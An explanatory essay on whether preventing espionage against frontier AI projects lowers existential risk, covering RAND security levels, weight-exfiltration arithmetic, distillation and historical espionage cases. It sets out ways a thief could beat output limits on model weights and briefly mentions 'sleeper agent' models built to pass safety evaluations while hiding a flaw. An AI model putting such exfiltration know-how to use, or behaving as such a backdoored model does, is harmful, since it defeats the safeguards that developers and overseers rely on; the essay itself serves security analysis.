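# Is preventing espionage against AI projects a priority for reducing existential risk?

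## What does it mean to oppose AI espionage without caring who wins?

AI espionage means covertly taking an AI project's systems, secrets or plans, whether by hacking, through an insider or otherwise. The main targets are frontier projects, the companies and state programmes that build AI at or near the best existing level. Most people who want to stop the spying also want a particular side to stay ahead. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer over a recording device hidden in a company conference room. The US director of national intelligence responded that the case showed why the country had to win the race to superintelligence, according to the Los Angeles Times in *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI conference room* (2026).

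Someone who does not mind who wins that race might still want to stop the spying. Their worry would be existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A 2021 report on nuclear espionage and AI governance made the case, cautiously. Its argument runs roughly like this:

1. Espionage narrows the lead of the most advanced project, since a follower has more to copy than a leader does.
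2. Espionage raises enmity, meaning how bad each project thinks it would be for a rival to succeed instead of itself.
3. Espionage spreads knowledge of how far rivals have got.
4. A small lead, high enmity and knowledge of rivals each make a catastrophe more likely, because they push projects to skimp on safety.
5. So espionage raises existential risk, and people who want to lower that risk have a reason to oppose it even if they have no preference between the project spied on and the project doing the spying.

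The evidence for the first premise is mostly historical. Spies may have helped the Soviet Union build its first atomic bomb two or three years sooner. The fourth premise relies on game theory, chiefly the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In a later model, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, however, a narrower gap does not always mean more danger.

The 2021 argument also came with two reservations. First, secrecy, the obvious defence against spies, may make AI systems harder for outsiders to understand and check. Second, vetting can weaken a safer project, because a less scrupulous competitor can hire the researchers who fail its background checks.

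### What there is to steal

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights, which RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) describes as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model. They can also retrain it to remove its developer's safeguards and pass the result on, a danger that *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists among the reasons for guarding weights. Nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights as of December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

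Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods that let a project train or run better models with the same resources, are very valuable. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, cites an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. On that trend, a rival who gets a year's worth of these methods early can do with one chip what would otherwise take nearly three. Some of these secrets run to tens of thousands of lines of code, but others are tiny. Experts at the study's workshop thought that the central idea of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

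Stolen weights can be used immediately but become outdated as newer models appear. A stolen method takes longer to use and is useless without the chips, data and engineers to apply it, but a thief who has those can use it in successive generations of models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore think that some methods are strategically more valuable than any single model.

AI projects also have secrets about their computing systems. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied more than two thousand pages to a personal account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology* (2026). The pages covered Google's custom chips, its networking cards and the software that makes thousands of chips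 work as one supercomputer. Ding told potential investors that he could build such a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

Spies can also target a project's plans, including what it will build next, when, and what its leaders tell the government. Another target is tacit know-how, the skill that researchers have but cannot fully write down, such as a sense of which experiments are worth running. Because documents can't fully capture this know-how, it mostly moves with people. Staff often move between AI companies, and *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* (Mint, 2026) treats that movement as a leak in its own right.

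### Copying, observing and their neighbours

What Ding did was copying espionage: it hands over the technology itself. Observing espionage tells the spy how far a rival has got and what it intends, and transfers no technology. The OpenAI recorder, if the allegations are right, looks more like this second kind. The room hosted leadership meetings and briefings with government officials, and the company reported no sign that the engineer had improperly taken weights or source code. (The engineer's lawyer disputes the talk of foreign espionage, and the only charge concerns illegal recording.)

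The distinction matters because the premises do not apply equally to copying and observing. Copying works mainly through the first premise, by shrinking the lead, and observing works mainly through the third. The second premise depends on somebody getting caught, since undiscovered spying does not make anyone angrier. Even a failed attempt can sour relations if it is discovered. Investigators recovered no files from the recorder's memory card, but the case still alarmed Washington.

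Some other practices resemble espionage and are often reported alongside it. One is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. It requires access to the stronger model, which any paying customer may have, but not to its weights. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, accused three Chinese firms of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, as Computer Weekly reported in *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* (2026). Anthropic also called distillation a widely used and legitimate training method, since laboratories routinely distil their own models into cheaper ones. The US government has taken a harder line, with a White House memo describing campaigns to steal the capabilities of American models, as Semafor reported in *US accuses China of AI theft* (2026).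 Distillation can shrink a lead much as copying the weights does, but it requires different defences, because securing the weights doesn't stop customers from collecting a model's answers.

Miles Brundage's *Why Security Comes First* defines security as the inability to be stolen or tampered with, which covers both theft and sabotage, and many of the same measures protect against both. But a saboteur may not steal anything. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* gives the example of "sleeper agent" models, which researchers built to pass safety evaluations while hiding a flaw. Unlike theft, sabotage might cause a project to lose its lead or to deploy a dangerous system believing it to be safe.

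Open release, the deliberate publication of a model's weights, spreads a system further than most thefts would. It also gives rivals less cause for enmity, because it betrays nobody. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that stolen weights carry risks like those of openly released ones, but potentially without any of the mitigations, because the developer never prepared the model for release.

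### The impartial observer

An impartial observer, as meant here, wants existential risk to be as low as possible and cares which project succeeds only insofar as that affects the risk. One test of impartiality is to imagine two projects swapping names and flags while everything else stays the same, including their skill, their caution, their resources, and what they would do with success. An impartial observer would judge a theft between them the same way after the swap, while a patriot's or shareholder's judgment might change.

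What this observer wants to keep down can be written as a sum. Suppose there are n projects, and let success mean building an AI powerful enough to transform the world. Write pᵢ for the chance that project i succeeds first, and rᵢ for the chance of an existential catastrophe if it does. Total risk is then

R = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + pₙrₙ

Theft can change the first factor by making the thief likelier to win. It can change the second, for instance if a leader who feels a rival close behind cuts short its safety tests. And it can change n, when stolen technology lets somebody into the race who could not have entered it otherwise. (The sum leaves out catastrophes that come before anyone has succeeded, such as a terrorist group's use of a stolen model to make a pathogen. Those need a term of their own.)

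If every project is equally careful, changes in the first factor cancel out. For example, if r is 15% for both of two rivals, total risk is 15% whether the odds between them are 80 to 20 or 50 to 50. A theft that only shifts those odds hurts only the victim and is no loss to an impartial observer. All three effects in the 2021 argument avoid this problem because they raise risk through the second factor, by changing how projects behave.

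### When the thief is less careful

Projects probably aren't equally careful, though, which makes it harder to be indifferent about who wins. The figures below are invented only to show the arithmetic. Suppose that the victim would run a 10% risk of catastrophe and the thief 20%.

| Situation | Chance victim / thief succeeds first | Risk if victim / thief does | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless thief, before the theft | 80% / 20% | 10% / 20% | 12% |
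| After it, behaviour unchanged | 60% / 40% | 10% / 20% | 14% |
| After it, both cut corners | 60% / 40% | 12% / 22% | 16% |
| Careful thief, before the theft | 80% / 20% | 20% / 10% | 18% |
| After it, behaviour unchanged | 60% / 40% | 20% / 10% | 16% |
| After it, both cut corners | 60% / 40% | 22% / 12% | 18% |

If the thief is careless, theft does harm even if neither project changes its behaviour. It can also do harm by bringing in a third project. If that project has a 30% risk and takes ten percentage points from the leader's chance of winning, the total risk rises from 12% to 14%.

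So the observer in the first three rows does want the victim to win. This preference still passes the test of swapped names, because the observer would favor the more cautious project whichever side it was on. In the last three rows, the same observer would welcome a theft that only shifted the odds, and would be neutral about one that also led both projects to take two percentage points more risk.

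An observer might thus be indifferent to whose values prevail, to who is careful, or to both. Opposing espionage without caring who wins assumes only the first kind of indifference. Someone who also didn't care who is careful would be ignoring half of the calculation, and it is hard to see how they could claim to care about existential risk.

The first indifference has a limit. A project that used its success to establish a permanent global tyranny would arguably have destroyed humanity's prospects, so that outcome counts toward its r, as accidents do. A project's values therefore matter to the observer only if they are bad enough to make its success a catastrophe. Otherwise, the observer does not mind whether the company or government they like better gets the credit and the profits.

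Real arguments tend to mix impartial reasons with partisan ones. *DeepSeek's boss just made the case for export controls* (2026), from Transformer, a weekly newsletter on AI policy, argues that it is bad for the United States if China has better AI models. An impartial observer can set that aside. But the article also claims that Chinese companies have much worse safety practices than American ones and tend to release their weights, which risks giving non-state actors dangerous capabilities. If that is true, it affects both r and n, so the observer has to take it seriously. However, people readily believe that their own side is the careful one, so an impartial case that rests entirely on the rival's carelessness deserves some suspicion. A case that would still hold if both sides were equally careful is stronger.

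Theft can also make the thief less careless. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider a spy who learned of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers, before its inventors published it. They argue that the spy's employer could have made its models both more usable and better aligned with their makers' intentions. A thief who takes a safety technique may lower its own r, though a more useful model presumably also raises the thief's chance of winning.

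### Good, and worth prioritising

If theft raises total risk, then preventing it is good, at least when prevention has no downsides. But whether it should be a priority also depends on what else the same people and money could do.

The comparison depends on how much harm a theft would do, how much some extra effort would lower the chance of one, and how much risk the precautions would add. In the second row of the table, theft added two percentage points to total risk. A programme that made such a theft one percentage point less likely would, ignoring side effects, lower existential risk by 0.02 percentage points, or one part in 5,000. That would be a remarkable return on one engineer's year and possibly a poor one on ten billion dollars. The programme also has to achieve more than the engineer or the money would have achieved elsewhere, such as in research on making AI systems safe.

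Security precautions have drawbacks. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage points out that restricting access to the weights makes it harder for some employees to contribute to the project. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues decline to say which secrets deserve protection, and leave organisations to weigh each secret's value and potential for misuse against the burden of protecting it. *Peter Jordan's quick takes* describes a consensus that stronger security at leading AI laboratories would be good, but suggests that it could make matters worse.

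An impartial observer also has to ask what would happen without their help. AI companies lose money when rivals steal from them, so they already pay for security, and an outsider's dollar may only replace one that the company would have spent anyway. But a company counts its own losses, and most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who own no shares in it. The observer can probably help most by supporting protection that reduces overall existential risk and that companies would not buy themselves.

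## How well are frontier AI projects protected now, and could a state be kept out?

Leading AI companies' current security would probably stop most criminals but not a determined intelligence service. An impartial observer can help close that gap only if someone knows how, and security specialists disagree about whether anyone does.

### RAND's five levels

Most people who argue about this use a scale from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*. A system at a given security level (SL) should be able to stop a particular class of attacker. The levels are cumulative, so SL3 includes all the measures of SL1 and SL2.

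| Level | Attackers it should stop | A typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Staff need more than a password to log in |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights stay on servers and never go onto staff laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
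| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware caps how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights |
| SL5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states care about most | Outside production use, weights stay on a network with no link to the outside world |

Moving from SL2 to SL3 largely means defending against a company's own staff. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. At SL4, a company no longer relies on ordinary software and general-purpose hardware for its most critical protections, because a state may know of many flaws that nobody else has found. The number of independent layers of defence also rises, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5, in case some fail.

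The top class of attack is far more powerful than the others. RAND compares it to about a thousand experts working for years on one target, with a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND therefore claims less for SL5 than for the lower levels. It says systems at those levels "can likely thwart" their attackers, but that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them, so a company could reach SL5 and still have its weights stolen.

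To estimate what each class of attacker can do, RAND's researchers listed 38 methods of attack and interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The experts scored each method from 1 to 5 for each class. Each score represents the rough chance that a single operation using that method would succeed against an average technology company with only SL1 defences. The researchers then asked the experts to correct the draft scores and held workshops to debate them. Because some experts gave only ranges or comments, the final scores are judgements of where opinion centred. In one example from RAND's announcement of the report, an amateur has less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the most capable state has more than an 80% chance.

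In these figures, an attack counts as a success if it gets the thief closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain, so the chance of a complete theft may be much lower. But a state can try repeatedly. If it ran five independent operations, each with a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A company at SL3 would also be a harder target than the one the experts had in mind. The scores therefore don't measure how likely a top state is to steal the weights of a company at SL3, which is what an impartial observer most needs to know.

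The experts mostly agreed about weaker attackers but were deeply divided about states. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against everybody, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation. RAND suspects its scores may be too low. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the public never hears about the vast majority of the most heavily resourced state attacks, so known attacks don't show much of what the best attackers can do.

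### Where the companies stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. According to a Reuters story in Daily Sabah, the newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the account. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that neither fully meets even SL3 (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, 2026). *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, puts frontier companies broadly at SL3.

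A company with that rating can withstand conventional attacks but remains vulnerable to technically advanced states, according to the Greek news site Protothema. If the company is just below SL3, it may also have gaps in its defences against organised criminals and its own employees, depending on which measures it lacks.

Linwei Ding stole from Google without exploiting a secret software flaw, which shows how little an insider may need. Prosecutors also described Chinese state programmes that offer researchers abroad salaries, research funds and laboratory space for sending their knowledge back, according to a letter in Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026). A state with an excellent hacking service may therefore be able to get AI secrets from insiders instead of by hacking.

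In response to the Financial Times report, Anthropic called for more investment against advanced state attackers and said that protecting the most powerful models was a national security matter for government and industry together, according to Protothema. It also said that it had delayed its next training run by at least six weeks and moved dozens of employees to security work, according to the Israeli news site ynet. OpenAI told the newspaper that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Neither reply, as reported, disputes the rating. Anthropic had already conceded in an August risk report that its measures were not enough against sophisticated insiders or government hackers using advanced techniques, and said that no leading developer had reached the level required, according to The Free Press Journal.

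The Financial Times report contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models, as ynet points out. That is only mildly reassuring, because a successful theft by a top intelligence service might leave nothing for a newspaper to find. There are also some signs of trouble elsewhere:

- Officials and data centre operators told the consultancy Gladstone AI about an attack on a leading American company's AI data centre in which the attackers stole intellectual property, according to TIME's *Exclusive Report*.
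- In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took information about its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*.
- In April 2026 a group of unauthorised users reportedly reached Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, through access that the company had given a contractor, according to the same article.
- In October 2026 friendly hackers testing for weaknesses got into Anthropic's Slack, its internal chat system, through flaws in other companies' products. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, called this the scariest hack of a period that had seen many.

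None of these reports describes a theft of weights, though RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Staff presumably use the two chat systems to discuss research ideas, schedules and strategy, so a spy trying to observe a project might learn more from a month of messages than from a file of weights. RAND's scale measures the protection of weights, so a company could improve its rating without making its conversations much safer.

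In April 2026 Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley wrote to nine AI companies. They asked each company whether it could robustly secure its model weights against China, how many people had privileged access to those weights, and whether it had a policy of reporting suspected thefts to the government.

Companies also set their own security requirements. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 lists weight security among the protections for its ASL-3 models. An AI safety level (ASL) reflects how dangerous a model's abilities are and therefore what precautions it needs, while RAND's similarly named security levels, such as SL3, describe which attackers a system can stop.

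### Could anyone reach SL5?

In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish described preventing theft by states as one of the most tractable problems in AI safety. Ladish is a former member of Anthropic's security team who now runs the nonprofit Palisade Research. Unlike giving AI systems the right goals, the problem requires no new fundamental science, since engineers already know a great deal about securing each part of a computer system, but it still requires a lot of expensive work. Citing RAND, Ladish said the necessary research and development might take five years. He guessed, without much confidence, that full protection would cost about a third of an AI company's budget.

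No company would want to pay that alone, because it would lose ground to competitors who spent the money on better models. Ladish therefore expected commercial incentives to get companies to SL3 or perhaps SL4, but not to SL5. He proposed a partnership in which government contributes money and expertise. Rosen similarly says that companies would benefit from classified assessments of what foreign intelligence services can do.

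Sceptics doubt that money and expertise would be enough. Defenders have to cover every route in, including the chips, cooling equipment, outside software and staff, while a spy agency needs to find only one and can keep trying for years. In one of Ladish's own examples, Chinese hackers obtained plans for the F-35 fighter by first breaking into less secure contractors, even though the US government had every reason to protect the plans. A frontier model is arguably harder to guard than an aircraft design because customers send it requests all day and engineers keep changing the software around it.

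The sceptics can also argue that competition makes good security self-defeating, even if the measures themselves work. If one company accepted complete isolation and the delays that came with it, a less careful rival might overtake it, and the best model in the world would again be poorly guarded.

Brundage accepts much of this. He notes that requiring security clearances for everyone at American frontier companies is not viable, because so many essential employees are not citizens. But he thinks the sceptics overlook some successes. Countries have kept nuclear weapons both safe from thieves and ready for use. The organisations that vouch for the identity of websites routinely protect their secret keys, which would be worth billions of dollars to a criminal, even though billions of people rely on them.

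The keys are the better comparison, because people benefit from them without holding them, much as customers get answers from a model without getting its weights. However, a key is a short number that can be kept in one small device. A large model has to run across many chips and produce a lot of output, so a thief has more places to find the weights and more traffic in which to hide the theft.

In 2024, RAND researchers wrote that reaching SL5 was not yet possible. But RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concluded that companies or governments could use existing technology to build SL5 facilities for running trained models. The proposed design divides the computer system into strictly separate parts and connects them with data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction. It would also use mathematical proofs to check that the most important components behave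 as intended.

This weakens the claim that nobody can protect a model while it is in use. But such a centre would have limited connections, fixed software and tight restrictions on who could enter, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It would suit a finished model that a few officials consult, but not a popular chatbot or a model still in development, which researchers need to retrain and modify. That is a serious limitation, because a company's most capable model is often unfinished or unreleased. The centres are still a proposal, and RAND urges others to begin detailed design and prototyping. The claim that they would provide SL5 protection will rest on engineering arguments until skilled attackers have tried to break into a working one.

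Existing data centres may be a further obstacle. Gladstone told TIME that dozens of sites might be impossible to upgrade to the required level of security. If so, anyone who wants data centres to be secure in 2029 has to influence what companies build now.

If a government required every frontier company to meet the same security standard, no domestic competitor could gain by skimping. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". A RAND study of how such rules could work looked at nuclear, chemical and health-care security and found that effective regimes need capable leadership and institutions, clear requirements, ways of verifying compliance, and enforcement. A national rule would not bind foreign projects, though, so it would remove only part of the pressure to cut corners.

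### Guarding a very large file

Brundage's more distinctive argument is that defenders should concentrate on model weights because they are unusually easy to guard. The weights are enormous, and hardly anyone needs to handle them directly, since even the company's own researchers can do almost all their work by sending requests to a model and receiving its answers. Engineers could therefore design a data centre that sends out answers but makes the weights very hard to extract.

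A small calculation shows how far size alone can help. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to HaystackID's *DoorDash AI inquiry turns model selection into a governance test*. Moonshot has published the weights, so nobody needs to steal them, but the model gives a realistic size. At one byte per parameter, the file is 2,800 gigabytes. Suppose that hardware limits a data centre to sending out L gigabytes a day, and that a thief can use a fraction f of that traffic without anyone noticing. The number of days the thief needs to remove a file of S gigabytes is then

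T = S / (f × L)

| Outbound limit per day | Time if the thief uses all of it | Time if the thief can use only 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 GB | 7 hours | 28 days |
| 1,000 GB | 3 days | 9 months |
| 100 GB | 28 days | 8 years |
| 10 GB | 9 months | 77 years |

Text takes up little space, which helps Brundage's case. A thousand words of English take about 6,000 bytes, so even a limit of 100 gigabytes a day would allow about 17 million answers of that length. A thief who could use only 1% of the traffic would need about eight years to steal the model, which would be obsolete by then.

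Output limits give less protection to a very popular service. A billion such answers a day come to about 6,000 gigabytes, and if they all leave from one place, the limit has to be at least that high. A thief who hid the file in 1% of that traffic would have all of it in under seven weeks. Images and video would require a higher limit still. This is the strongest version of the sceptics' point about constant use. It may also help to explain a dispute among the experts RAND interviewed, since each side could be right about a different kind of service. Some called output limits extremely useful and nearly painless, while others considered them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

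A thief also has ways to beat the clock. Storing each parameter in half a byte, at some cost in quality, would halve the time. If a company runs the same model at ten sites, a thief with access to all of them could take a different tenth of the file from each and finish ten times sooner. And a limit on the cables does nothing about somebody who walks out with a copy, since 2,800 gigabytes fits on a drive small enough for a pocket. Brundage therefore combines the limits with guards, inspections of the cables, and a rule that several people must approve any transfer of weights. (None of this prevents distillation.)

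The other half of Brundage's argument, that few people need direct access, is also disputed. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights could be secure only if a company limited access to perhaps a few dozen people or fewer. Others thought such a limit was unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. Better software could ease the disagreement by letting researchers run and adjust a model without being able to copy it. Brundage wants governments and philanthropists to pay for shared, well-documented software of this type, so that many companies could adopt it instead of designing their own. He also wants them to fund confidential computing, which is meant to protect weights even while chips are using them. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step, although in 2024 it was not ready for real products.

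Algorithmic secrets, unlike weights, are too small for their size to slow a thief down. Even a large one, such as a program of 50,000 lines with about 40 characters in each, is only two megabytes. At the rate that would make stealing the weights take eight years, copying the program would take three minutes. An employee can memorize a smaller secret, and Brundage suspects that protecting a large share of such secrets would cost too much.

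Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful. They list 44 ways to steal a method and propose a five-level security scale for methods, similar to the one for weights. The main defence is compartmentalisation, dividing up knowledge so that few people or computers hold a complete secret. The first two levels mostly extend ordinary good practice, and the third adds formal classification of secrets and checks on insiders. They think companies can make meaningful improvements at every level. But keeping a method from the most capable states could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and restrictions on travel, remote work and communication. Some of those measures might take years and need government support. It is hard to imagine a present-day AI company accepting all of this, so Brundage's pessimism seems about right for the most valuable methods.

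He does not think this makes guarding the weights pointless. A thief still needs chips to use a stolen method, and governments can control chips more easily than ideas. Chip controls help less against a state that already has plenty of chips, because it could use stolen methods to train a comparable model.

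## How much does theft help the thief catch up?

Theft usually saves a capable follower some time but doesn't keep it level with the leader for long. In the best-documented case, it saved perhaps two or three years. In AI, the time saved would depend mainly on what the thief takes and how many chips the thief can use with it.

### The Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test. The bomb was a copy of the plutonium device the Americans had tested. Two spies in the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, had separately sent the design to Moscow.

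The design was especially valuable because it helped the Soviets get around a shortage of high-quality uranium ore, whose world supply the Western Allies had tried to corner. The simplest atomic bomb fires one piece of enriched uranium into another. The Soviets could make plutonium from the poor ore they had, but a plutonium bomb needs a more complicated mechanism, in which explosives squeeze the core until a chain reaction starts. Spies supplied the design for that mechanism. The leak thus weakened a control on materials, much as a stolen training method could weaken today's controls on chips.

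The spies passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material, including methods of enriching uranium, designs for the Oak Ridge plant in Tennessee and data on a Canadian reactor. But Soviet engineers also learned from the Smyth Report, an official account of the project that the US government published days after the bombing of Hiroshima. They used it as a checklist of problems to solve and as a primer for thousands of new engineers and workers, so some of the time they saved was due to publication rather than theft.

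In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway estimated that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence. If so, spying cut the American lead from six or seven years to four. His estimate is an expert's judgement rather than a calculation. According to a CIA history, American analysts made a similar prediction in October 1946, expecting a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. They had very little evidence, though, so the match may be luck.

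The Soviet Union could have gained more from atomic espionage than it did. A stolen British report that a bomb was feasible helped persuade Stalin to consider restarting nuclear research in 1942, according to The New York Review of Books. But Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge, couldn't tell his colleagues about the spying, so he slipped ideas into meetings and seminars and they did their own research, according to Carnegie Corporation's (1995) summary of Holloway's book. Soviet leaders also felt no urgency, even when the Americans were about to test a bomb. An AI company that had to hide a theft from its own researchers might similarly waste some of what it stole.

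Another historian, Michael Gordin, doubts that the spying saved any time. In *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), he points out that the Soviets laboriously checked what the spies sent, because it could have been American disinformation and the project's leaders feared execution if the first test failed. Holloway's view seems more likely, because checking a design is normally quicker than inventing one. Gordin concedes that the stolen data removed a lot of uncertainty, which can matter even if it saves no time.

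Suppose that a country working alone would need either four or eight years to build a weapon, with equal chances, but exactly six with a stolen design. The theft saves no time on average, but it removes the leader's even chance of staying ahead for eight years. The thief can also plan around the date. On one account, Stalin backed North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950, after refusing in 1948, partly because he expected the new Soviet bomb to deter the Americans. Similarly, an AI company that learns which of five training methods worked for a rival can skip the other four, even if it repeats the successful experiment before trusting it.

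### East German factories and Chinese jet engines

The Soviet bomb is only one case, and industrial espionage provides a larger sample. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) measured what East Germany gained from two decades of spying on the West. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, logged everything its foreign informants sent. The surviving log lists 189,725 items from 1970 to 1989, with keywords for each. Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to match the items to 16 sectors of industry and checked whether East German productivity caught up faster in the sectors that received more items.

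The working-paper version, Glitz and Meyersson (2017), gives this as its main result:

change in productivity gap over three years = −0.049 × items received per million euros of output + other factors

Productivity here means how much a sector produces from given amounts of labour and capital, and the gap is the logarithm of the ratio of West German to East German productivity. The other factors include patents and the initial gap. A typical difference between a heavily and a lightly targeted sector (one standard deviation) was 1.4 items per million euros. A difference of that size would narrow the gap by 0.049 × 1.4, or about 7 percentage points.

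Spies don't choose their targets at random, which could distort this comparison. If the Stasi concentrated on sectors that were about to fall behind, for example, spying would look less useful than it was. Glitz and Meyersson therefore made a second estimate using only informants who were already in place in 1970, before the Stasi's later priorities could affect where they worked. A third estimate used the gaps left by informants who stopped reporting, often because they had retired or lost their jobs. Both estimates were larger than the main one. They also found no clear link between the spying and West Germany's productivity relative to 18 other countries, which supports the main result because those countries never saw the stolen material.

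Overall, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War without the spying. The gain was useful but did not bring East Germany close to catching up. In electronics, the most heavily targeted sector, West German productivity rose from 4.8 times the East German level in 1972 to 5.2 times in 1989. The working paper estimates that it would have reached 6.6 times without the spying.

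Most of the benefit came from a small share of the items. Only 2.8% of the items the Stasi graded received the top mark, and these had by far the largest measured effect. However, items with low marks also seemed to help more than average ones, so the grades may not be very reliable. If AI secrets are similar, a company could prevent much of the harm by protecting a few of them very well.

Spying also helped East Germany most where its productivity was already close to the West's. The estimated effect was about twelve times as large in the quarter of cases with the smallest productivity gap as in the quarter with the largest, where it was too small to distinguish from zero. Engineers who were nearly level with their Western counterparts could presumably make better use of the stolen information.

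The stolen material partly replaced East Germany's own research. Sectors that received more of it later filed fewer patents. In the working paper's simulation, East German industry without espionage would have made up about a quarter of the lost ground through its own work. Adding up what a thief takes will therefore overestimate how much the theft shortens the lead.

*The benefits of industrial espionage*, from the Barcelona School of Economics, notes that East Germany had a planned economy under a trade embargo and that spying has changed a lot since then. So the 13.3% figure is not a forecast for AI. The finding that close followers gain most is more likely to apply to AI, because studies of weapons suggest the same pattern.

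In *Why China has not Caught up yet* (2018), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that weapons have become so complex that they are harder to copy than they used to be, despite better communications. Their summary of the research in The Washington Post, *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* (2019), describes how Soviet spies obtained blueprints of the supersonic airliner Concorde, but Soviet metallurgy was not good enough to reproduce it. Sometimes even the original maker can't repeat its own work. In the 1990s the US Navy found that nobody had written down how to make Fogbank, a material used in its nuclear warheads, and reproducing it took $69 million and more than a decade.

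The Gillis nevertheless think that stolen information can be very helpful to a country that has almost caught up. Engineers on the F-117 stealth aircraft estimated that the last tenth of the work accounted for 40% of the total cost, and one missing detail at that stage can hold up a whole project. This is a concern for leading AI companies because their closest rivals are only months behind.

### What a thief gets from an AI project

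Model weights are much easier to copy than an airliner. A stolen file of weights is the finished product, and a copy works as well as the original. The thief also needs software to run it, which could take a long time to rebuild from the weights alone. But anyone with enough access to a company's systems to copy the weights could probably take the software too.

The thief still needs chips to run a stolen model. The Chinese model Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes when compressed, and one recommended set-up uses at least 64 AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. A government or large company can easily get that many. Running enough copies to serve a whole economy, or to do the work of thousands of programmers, is much harder. Chip supply therefore limits how much a thief can do with the model more than whether they can use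 it at all.

China has far fewer AI chips than its rivals. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models. It's About Compute*, Jordan Schneider, who runs the ChinaTalk newsletter, says the rest of the world has 10 or 12 times as much computing power as China. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an estimate that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and wants tighter chip controls, so it has an interest in stressing how much chips matter, but Schneider's figure also suggests a very large gap.

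A national ratio can make the victim look safer than it is, though. Suppose that the leading country has 11 units of computing power, divided equally among four companies, and that each company uses three-quarters of its share to serve customers. Each then has about 0.7 units left for research. A state with a single unit that devoted all of it to research with a stolen model would have more than any of them. (A real government would probably struggle to take that many chips away from its own companies and their customers.)

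In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee doubts that a thief could make much money from stolen weights, since the original developer can serve the model more cheaply and free models are often only a few months behind. The weights reveal the model's architecture but little else about how the developer made it, so they don't help much with building the next one. An exception is a model trained on the developer's internal documents, because the thief might be able to get company secrets by asking the model for them.

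Algorithmic secrets stay useful for longer than weights, but they don't make up for a severe shortage of chips. If better methods halve the necessary computing power every eight months, as in the RAND estimate, an 11-to-1 disadvantage in computing power equals about three and a half halvings, or 28 months of progress. A spy who stole a year of unpublished methods would make up less than half of that. The actual gap between American and Chinese models is much smaller than 28 months, so Chinese companies must be compensating in other ways, for instance by using published research.

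Anthropic also argues that companies need chips to run the experiments that lead to new methods. If that's right, a thief with few chips can copy existing methods but will be slow to discover new ones, and would have to keep stealing to keep up.

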